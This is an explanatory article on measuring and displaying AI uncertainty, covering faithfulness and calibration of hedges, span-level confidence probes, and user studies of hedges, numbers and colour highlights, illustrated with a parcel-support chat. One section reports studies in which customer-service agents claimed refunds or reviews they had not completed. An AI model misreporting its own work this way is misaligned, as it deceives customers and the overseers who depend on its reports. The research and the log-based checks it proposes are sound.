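Decisiveness is the probability that a reader would give the claim, judging only by its wording. To measure confidence, Yona and colleagues ask the model the same question 20 more times and count the share of answers that don't contradict the claim. If 8 of the 20 answers blame something other than the storm, confidence is 0.6. "The storm caused the delay" then has a decisiveness of 1 and a faithfulness of 0.6. If readers take "probably" to mean 70 percent, "The delay is probably due to the storm" has a decisiveness of 0.7 and a faithfulness of 0.9.

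A faithful answer can still be false. If the model gives the same wrong refund period all 20 times and states it without hedging, the answer gets a perfect faithfulness score of 1.

### Four ways to estimate confidence

An application can estimate confidence in four main ways:

- *Word probabilities* are the figures behind Bo and colleagues' red and pink highlighting. They cost almost nothing, but a low one may only mean that the model had synonyms to choose from.
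- *Repeated answers* show whether the model gives the same answer each time. Asking ten times costs about ten times as much.
- *Stated confidence* is the number the model gives when asked how sure it is.
- A *probe* is a small program that reads the model's internal values and has learned which patterns accompany uncertainty. Developers need access to those values, which they don't normally have for commercial models.

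*SPANUQ* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) compared all four methods with human judgements. Five annotators checked 2,000 spans from answers by Qwen3-14B, an openly available model, and judged 18.6 percent of them false. For each method, the team then removed the 20 percent of spans it rated most uncertain and measured the share of errors in the rest.

| Method | Errors among the remaining spans |
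|---|---|
| Random removal | 18.6% |
| Stated confidence | 16.4% |
| Repeated answers | 16.1% |
| Word probabilities | 15.2% |
| SpanUQ's probe | 10.5% |

A mixed interface needs scores for individual spans, but the repeated-answer and stated-confidence methods gave each answer only one score, so they couldn't identify a wrong date in an otherwise correct paragraph.

SpanUQ finds the spans and scores them in one step. In one example, the answer is that Marie Curie was a Polish physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1901. SpanUQ assigns an uncertainty score of 0.08 to "Polish physicist" and 0.81 to "1901" (the prize was in 1903).

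To train the probe, Zhang and colleagues had the model answer each question 20 more times. Another model checked whether each of those answers supported or contradicted each span. If 4 supported it and 16 contradicted it, the span's uncertainty was 16/20, or 0.8. The probe learned to predict this number from a single answer, and using it adds less than 3 percent to the model's running time.

In the human check, dropping the most uncertain fifth (200 of every 1,000 spans) removes about 102 of the 186 errors and leaves 84. A screen that highlighted those spans would catch just over half of the errors, and about half of its highlights would be on true statements. That could help an editor who checks every highlight, but a customer might soon ignore them.

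SpanUQ learned from comparisons of the model's own answers, so it can't detect a false claim that the model repeats every time. The comparison of five answers in the claim-checking panel has the same limitation. Annotators judged 5.8 percent of the spans with the lowest uncertainty to be false. The refund rule in the parcel chat could easily be this kind of error. If many web pages mention ten days, the model may give that figure every time, even though this carrier has a different rule.

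### How well models put uncertainty into words

Most chat products show words such as "probably" instead of a score. In 2024, Yona and colleagues tested five models from Google and OpenAI on factual questions. Their measure gives equal weight to every level of internal confidence, so a model that never hedges scores about 0.5. Without special instructions, the models did not hedge at all and scored between 0.52 and 0.57. Asking them to express uncertainty raised the best score to 0.70, which Gemini Ultra reached on one of the two question sets. But the models often hedged when their repeated answers agreed and sounded certain when those answers differed.

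*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 16 models and ten sets of questions. Average scores were between 0.36 and 0.54 without instructions, and between 0.50 and 0.62 with the best of several simple instructions. Telling a model that it was good at sensing its own uncertainty and giving it examples of hedged wording worked better. On one set of questions, the two together raised GPT-4o mini's score from 0.57 to 0.75, while the examples alone raised it to about 0.69.

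Improving a model's calibration can make its hedges less faithful to its internal uncertainty. Liu and colleagues tried two methods designed to match confidence to accuracy, and GPT-4o mini's faithfulness score on the same questions fell from 0.57 to 0.13 with one and to 0.21 with the other. A company that reports better calibration therefore hasn't shown that its model's "probably" reflects internal uncertainty.

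Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, measured the calibration of hedged wording. They trained a small program on human ratings to convert phrases into percentages, then compared the percentages with the share of correct answers. On a set of hard factual questions, instructing Claude Sonnet 4 to hedge reduced its calibration error from 0.54 to 0.20. The same instruction barely changed GPT-5's error, from 0.471 to 0.467, though letting GPT-5 reason for longer before answering did help. A developer who switches models therefore has to test the instruction again, because one that works well with the first model can fail with the next.

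A model might also use hedges consistently but with its own meanings. If "perhaps" always accompanied 80 percent agreement among repeated answers, software could show readers that percentage. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tested this kind of consistency with 13 models and 11 sets of questions. Liu and Cohan calculated the average internal confidence behind each phrase on one set, then used those averages to predict confidence on new questions from the same set and on other sets. For GPT-5, the predictions were off by an average of 0.11 on the same set and 0.26 on other sets.

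Gemini 3.1 Pro was more stable, with average errors of 0.08 and 0.12, but the confidence levels of its phrases typically varied by only about 8 percent of their average. If that average were 0.80, most phrases would be between about 0.74 and 0.86, so a reader would learn little from seeing "possibly" instead of "likely".

Much of the apparent order among phrases came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. For Qwen3-32B, the correlation between phrase rankings on different sets was 0.88 with unhedged sentences included and 0.27 without them. Designers therefore have some reason to treat a hedge as a sign of doubt, but little reason to convert "likely" into a percentage or one of five colours.

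### Stated confidence in newer models

Newer models do better on some tests when they state their confidence as a number. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports an average calibration error of about 7 points for both Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 at its standard setting, and 9 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The small, cheap Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had an error of 34 points, and a human tester had the lowest error.

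On another test, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol was much more overconfident, stating about 98 percent confidence on average but answering correctly about 82 percent of the time (*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, 2026). It put nearly all of its answers between 90 and 100 percent, so its stated confidence couldn't be used to tell right answers from wrong ones. Anthropic's Fable 5 used more of the scale. It was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

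Models can also predict, to some extent, how they will do on very hard tasks. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures in geometry that it gave itself at least an even chance of settling, and estimate its chances on each. The model then attempted 87 of them. In a random pair of one success and one failure, the success had the higher estimate about 71 percent of the time. Estimates this accurate are useful for deciding what to try first, but they are too weak to justify a "verified" badge.

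None of these tests resembles a support desk, and a model that is well calibrated on trivia can still be badly overconfident about a carrier's refund rules. A company would therefore have to measure calibration on its own customers' questions.

### "I have updated your address"

Claims about an agent's own actions are different because a record often shows whether they are true. If the agent writes "I have updated your address", the customer database contains either the new address or the old one.

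*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) analysed 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations with eight models. The simulation compares the final state of the database with the correct one. In one example, an airline agent confirmed a $686 refund, but the database had no record of it. The agent's last message claimed success in 45 to 48 percent of failed airline and retail tasks. These cases made up about one in ten of all airline and retail conversations. A few of the claims may have been partly true, since an agent could complete the action it mentioned but fail another part of the task.

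The share of failed tasks in which the model claimed success ranged from 13 percent for GPT-5.2 to 79 percent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason before it answers. Its reasoning often explained why an action should have worked without checking whether it had. In telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could also check the result, only 3 percent of failures came with a claim of success. Advani warns that telecom was just one setting and may have differed from the others in other ways.

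Asking another model to read the conversation was a poor check. The best model, when allowed to flag 10 percent of conversations, found only 13 percent of the false claims, partly because confident closing messages misled it. A simple program trained on word patterns found 72 percent, but half of its flags were false alarms.

Later models make similar claims about work they haven't done. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave 12 models sets of files to review, such as the code of a billing service. They counted a file as read if the agent had seen a single line found only in that file. Even by that standard, the agents left at least one file unread in 67.9 percent of runs. In 80.4 percent of those runs, the agent either claimed a complete review in its final report or didn't mention the unread files.

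| Model | Incomplete reviews | Claimed to be complete | Gap not mentioned | Gap admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 39 | 1 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 36 | 0 | 25 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 of 100 | 34 | 22 | 3 |

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read every file. Smyth and colleagues used the agents' logs to count the files they had read. An interface could do the same and show "Read 31 of 40 files" above the review, whatever the model wrote about its thoroughness.

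After an address change, the application should read the customer record again and insert the result verbatim, as it would a dispatch date. For example, it could show "Address on file: 12 Mill Lane. Changed 5 December, 10:42". If the update failed, the application has no confirmation to show and can hold back the agent's sentence. The confirmation should cover only what the record proves. A refund record shows that the shop issued the money, but the customer's bank may not have received it yet.

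### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave, asks for both calibration and faithfulness. Claude should base its uncertainty on evidence and sound reasoning and express no more or less confidence than it has. The constitution also asks Claude to be honest about what it did and didn't do. The three Claude models in Smyth and colleagues' test often fell short of that.

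Under OpenAI's Model Spec, models should express uncertainty when it would or should affect what the user does. The first version, from 2024, ranked outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. A model can't do well under this ranking by hedging everything, because a hedged right answer ranks below a confident one. GPT-5.6-sol tends to state about 98 percent confidence, so it gives many confident right answers but also many confident wrong ones.

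These documents set goals for training, and a developer can't treat them as a guarantee about any particular answer.

### Labelling the four lines

In the parcel chat, the application can write most of the labels itself:

| Line on the screen | Source label | Where the label comes from | Confidence label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Order 4471 left the warehouse on 2 December" | "From order 4471, read on 3 December" | The application's log | None |
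| "Your three open orders total $187.40" | "$42.15 + $96.30 + $48.95, from your open orders" | The log and the calculation | None |
| "The delay is probably due to the storm" | "AI's inference from the dispatch date and a weather alert" | The log for the inputs, the model for the type | "Probably", with no percentage |
| "Carriers usually refund after ten days" | "AI-written, no source in our records" | No matching entry in the log | None |

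The date doesn't need a confidence label because the log already shows that software copied it, and the model's confidence couldn't reveal an error in the record. Showing the three amounts along with the total lets the customer notice if an order is missing.

The model has to identify the storm remark as an inference, because the log records only which facts the model received. If it doesn't, the application can label the remark "AI-written, not in our records" instead. The word "probably" can stay as a sign of doubt, but nothing in the chat justifies a figure such as 70 percent.

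A confidence label on the refund line could be harmful. The model might repeat "ten days" in every answer and get a very high confidence score, making the riskiest line on the screen look like one of the safest. The application should look up the carrier's policy and leave the line out if it can't find one.

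## How do readers respond when a model says it is unsure?

A *hedge* is a word or phrase that signals doubt, such as "probably" in "The delay is probably due to the storm." A good hedge makes readers more careful about wrong claims without making them doubt correct ones. Researchers have tested hedges, percentages and colours as ways to signal doubt, but some studies measured only how much people trusted or liked an answer, not what they did with it.

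### "I'm not sure, but..."

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the first large experiments on this question. In it, 404 people in the United States, all free to search the web, answered eight yes-or-no medical questions that few people could answer from memory. Some of the same researchers later ran the experiment on links that used the invented system Theta.

Three of the four groups also saw answers attributed to an invented search engine. The researchers took the answers from Microsoft's Copilot and lightly edited them, and half were wrong. The first group saw answers without hedges. For the second group, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". For the third, half began with an impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The fourth group saw no AI answers.

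| What people saw | Gave the same answer as the AI | Correct overall | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | 80.9% | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person hedges on half | 74.8% | 72.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% |
| Impersonal hedges on half | 77.6% | 67.9% | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement with the AI and raised accuracy. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that could be due to chance. In an exploratory analysis (the last two columns), the improvement appeared to come from questions the AI got wrong. On those questions, about half of the people who saw first-person hedges still gave the AI's wrong answer, and people without the AI did better than any other group.

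Kim and colleagues chose at random which answers to hedge, so their results also show what happens when a hedge is misplaced. In the impersonal group, a hedge on a wrong answer raised the share of people who answered correctly from 32.8 to 48.0 percent, a gain of 15.2 points. A hedge on a right answer lowered it from 94.8 to 83.1 percent, a loss of 11.7 points. If *p* is the chance that a claim is right, the average effect of hedging it is:

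```
effect = (1 − p) × 15.2 − p × 11.7
```

On these figures, an impersonal hedge does more good than harm only if the claim has less than about a 57 percent chance of being right. For first-person hedges, the threshold is roughly 70 percent. Both estimates are rough and apply only if needless doubt and a missed error are equally bad, which would not be true for a drug dose.

First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system. They rated their willingness at an average of 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 for plain answers and 3.36 for impersonal hedges. One participant called the system "very non-committal". A company that chose its wording based on customer satisfaction could therefore drop the hedge that helped people most.

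### Answers without a hedge

Readers also draw conclusions when an answer has no hedge. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) had 25 people play a trivia game about the capitals of little-known countries. Players saw only the opening phrase of each answer from an AI agent called Marvin, such as "I'm certain it's" or "I'm not sure, maybe it's", and chose whether to rely on Marvin or look the answer up later.

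Readers relied on confidently worded answers nearly 90 percent of the time, and on plain statements, such as "The answer is", at nearly the same rate. They chose to look up about 90 percent of the hedged answers. A model that never hedges therefore sounds about as sure as one that keeps saying it is certain. In the parcel chat, readers would probably take "Carriers usually refund after ten days" as something the shop knows.

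The medical experiment offers weak evidence of the same effect. People in the impersonal group agreed with the unhedged answers 84.7 percent of the time, slightly more than the 80.9 percent for people who never saw a hedge. Kim and colleagues did not test this difference, and the first-person group did not show a similar increase. The difference would fit the implied truth effect that fact-checkers' warnings can have.

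Zhou and colleagues then tested whether people can learn how much to trust an agent's wording. New groups of 25 people played 50 rounds, saw Marvin's full answers and found out after each round whether they had chosen well. When Marvin's confidently worded answers were always right and its hedged answers always wrong, players made the right choice 97 percent of the time.

For another group, Marvin gave five confident wrong answers during the first 20 rounds and then expressed its confidence accurately. In the later rounds, these players chose correctly 86 percent of the time, while a group whose Marvin had at first hedged five right answers recovered to 98 percent. The groups were small, and the researchers removed the lowest-scoring fifth of players to exclude people who weren't trying, which will have raised the scores. But the results suggest that early overconfidence harms players' later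 choices more than early hesitation does.

People's dislike of hedges may be one reason models seldom use them. Developers often train models on human ratings of pairs of answers. Zhou and colleagues found hedges slightly more often in the answers that raters rejected (5.02 percent) than in those they chose (4.47 percent). A program trained on such ratings to score answers gave plain statements an average score of 4.03 and hedged ones −1.86.

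The effect of a hedge can also depend on the rest of the chat. In *REL-A.I.* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), players relied less on a moderately confident phrase such as "I believe it's" when the agent sounded very sure elsewhere. They relied more on answers that began with a greeting. The increase was under 2 percent on average, but many support chats open every reply with a greeting such as "I'm happy to help!"

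### What "very likely" means to a model and to a reader

A customer who notices a hedge may still misjudge how much doubt it expresses. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared what hedging phrases mean to people with how often GPT-4o was right when it used them. The human figures come from psychology studies in which people assigned probabilities to the phrases, with an average of 336 ratings for each. For the model's figures, the team had GPT-4o answer science quiz questions using hedges, then calculated the probability for each phrase that best predicted whether the answers were right.

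| Phrase | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|
| "Almost certain" | 67.7% | 92.0% |
| "I think" | 71.0% | 63.0% |
| "Very likely" | 35.5% | 85.3% |
| "Likely" | 0.0% | 65.5% |

Readers expect about 17 in 20 answers marked "very likely" to be right, but the fitted figure for GPT-4o is about 7 in 20. The phrases also rank differently for GPT-4o than for readers, since "I think" was a better sign of a right answer than "very likely".

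The exact numbers are weak evidence. A value of zero for "likely" can't be true of the model in general, and Duan and colleagues warn that estimates for rarely used phrases are unstable. The table covers one older model on one set of questions. Newer models may match human usage better, although in Liu and Cohan's test the meaning of GPT-5's hedges also changed between sets of questions.

### Words, numbers and colours

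A percentage doesn't have this ambiguity. According to Kim and colleagues' review of earlier research, numbers are more precise than words, but even experts often misinterpret them, and people tend to prefer words and find them more intuitive. The review also cites an experiment in which showing a system's confidence as a number improved people's performance. However, if the underlying estimate is poor, a figure such as "70 percent" can make it seem more reliable than it is.

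A colour can show which part of an answer is doubtful without adding any words. *Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) compared colours with numbers in two experiments, each with 104 IBM employees. Participants saw a question, an answer with deliberate errors and a source text they could assume was accurate. They first rated the plain answer, then six marked versions of it. The six versions used three designs, each applied once to phrases and once to single terms. One design coloured everything on a scale from red (contradicted by the source) to green (supported), another coloured only the parts that scored below a threshold, and the third added a number to every part.

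Participants most liked the version that coloured every phrase. On a seven-point scale, it raised trust from 2.63 to 3.31 in the first experiment and from 2.75 to 3.67 in the second. They found it easier to check than the plain answer in the first experiment, but in the second the difference could have been due to chance. The version that put numbers on single terms did worst. In the second experiment, it scored 3.57 for ease of checking, compared with 4.81 for the plain answer, and one participant complained that the numbers made the text hard to read.

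These ratings measure trust, ease and preference. Participants didn't have to make any decisions, so the experiments don't show that colours help people catch errors. The scores were also better than a real product could offer. The researchers set them by hand in the first experiment, and in the second, software calculated them by comparing the faulty answer with a correct one, which a real product wouldn't have.

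The rise in trust is also hard to interpret because everyone rated the plain answer first. Do and colleagues report that trust rose among people who had thought the plain answer inaccurate and fell among those who had thought it accurate. They suggest that the marks help people adjust their trust. But people who give an extreme rating often give a more moderate one the second time, which could produce the same pattern even if the colours had no effect.

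According to *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), designers expect marks of low confidence to reduce trust. In the IBM experiments, average trust rose even though the colours exposed errors, perhaps because people gave the system credit for admitting them. That could be a problem in a support chat, where a customer impressed by one red phrase may trust the rest too much.

There is also some evidence on decisions. In 2023, Spatharioti and colleagues tested colour-coded confidence in AI-assisted search. Kim and colleagues cite this among studies that support showing uncertainty to encourage appropriate reliance, particularly when confidence estimates are well calibrated. Bo and colleagues' red and pink highlighting worked less well.

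Another drawback of colour is that red and green look alike to many colour-blind readers, so Do and colleagues recommend using different colours or adding shading. A written "probably" avoids this problem and the trouble that screen readers have with colour.

### Should an interface show doubtful text or hide it?

If software has identified a claim as probably wrong, it could remove the claim instead of colouring it. Do and Geyer (2025), in *Hide or Highlight*, tested this with 148 employees of their own company. Participants read short biographies by ChatGPT in which, on average, 43 percent of the facts were wrong. They then judged whether a statement about the person was correct, and could open the Wikipedia article to check. Each group saw a different version of the biographies:

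| Version | Judgements correct | Trust (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 78% | 3.22 |
| Doubtful facts in orange | 66% | 3.23 |
| Reliable facts in blue | 78% | 3.31 |
| Doubtful facts removed, with "[..]" in their place | 86% | 3.87 |
| Doubtful facts made vague | 90% | 3.87 |

The vague version might change "moving to Paris in 1950" to "moving to another country in the 1950s". People who saw this version or the one with gaps judged significantly more statements correctly than people who saw orange highlights. These two groups also trusted the system more than the other groups did. Human annotators had checked every fact, so the highlights were accurate, but they didn't help. People who saw them scored lower than people who saw the original text, though the difference was not statistically significant.

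However, the test favoured hiding. Removing the errors left a biography with no false statements, so it deserved more trust. When asked about a statement that didn't appear in the text, readers could guess that it was false. Do and Geyer also corrected the vague versions by hand.

Software would make more mistakes than the annotators. If it removed the 20% of spans that SpanUQ's probe scored as most uncertain, about half of the deleted spans would be true, and the errors it missed would remain in a text that appeared free of errors. Highlighting the spans instead would at least let readers see the true statements.

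Vague wording can also leave out what the reader needs. "Refund times depend on the carrier" is safer than "Carriers usually refund after ten days", but it doesn't give the customer a deadline. The shop would have to add a link to the carrier's policy or a way to reach an employee.

### Marking the right part of a claim

In the storm remark, the storm and the delay are both real, and only the connection between them is doubtful. It would be better to colour "due to" than "storm", because the weather alert confirms the storm.

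*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that people agreed with the AI more often, and were more confident in their own answers, when uncertainty was marked on single words than when it was marked on relations between pieces of information. This suggests that marks on words are less effective at making people stop and think. It doesn't prove that relations are the better place for a mark, because less agreement is better only when the AI is wrong.

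Marking the well-supported parts can also mislead readers. In Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues' *HoT* (2025), a model tagged the facts from the question that its answer relied on, and readers saw them highlighted. The highlights helped people with limited time recognise right answers more quickly and accurately. But when the answer was wrong, the highlights tended to convince people it was right.

*U-Lens*, a tool for checking long answers, is meant to direct people to problems and help them decide what to do about them. Before building it, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people to highlight anything doubtful in long texts by a model. The participants marked single dates, whole paragraphs and contradictions. In one contradiction, an object had "already been observed" in 1054 but was "first detected" in 1968, a problem that a confidence score on either date alone would not explain.

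U-Lens groups doubtful content into a list of things to check, with the most important first, and shows why each is doubtful and what the reader could do next. In a test with 18 people who had limited time or effort for checking, it made checking more efficient than ordinary confidence marks did. It also reduced the workload people reported and helped them focus their effort where it mattered. Like SpanUQ, it can miss errors that the model makes confidently. Both versions in the test showed some form of uncertainty, so the study didn't measure how much ordinary confidence marks help compared with none.

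### A few specific hedges, or marks on everything?

In the medical experiment, misplaced hedges made people reject right answers, which supports hedging sparingly. People also stop noticing warnings that appear all the time. Kim and colleagues' participants had to guess why the system was unsure. Of the 186 who saw hedges, 102 thought it had been unable to answer the question properly, but a few thought it was avoiding liability or trying to seem more human. A specific hedge should prevent such guesses by telling the customer what is missing, such as "The carrier hasn't given a reason for the delay. There was a storm on its route." However, none of these experiments compared a specific hedge with a general one.

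The argument for marking everything is that people read plain text as confident. If only some phrases are highlighted, readers might assume that the software had checked the rest, some of which would still be false. Colouring every phrase avoids this mistake, and the IBM employees preferred that design.

But a confidence scale would work badly in the parcel chat. It needs a score for every phrase, including the dispatch date, and the software has a record only of where that date came from. The refund remark might well be marked green, for high confidence.

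Full marking makes more sense for an editor who has a long report to check and time to use the colours. But 39 coloured words in one answer may have been too many for some of the IBM employees, and Do and colleagues suggest letting users switch off the marks on accurate terms. An editor who does so reads unmarked text again, but knows what the missing colour means.
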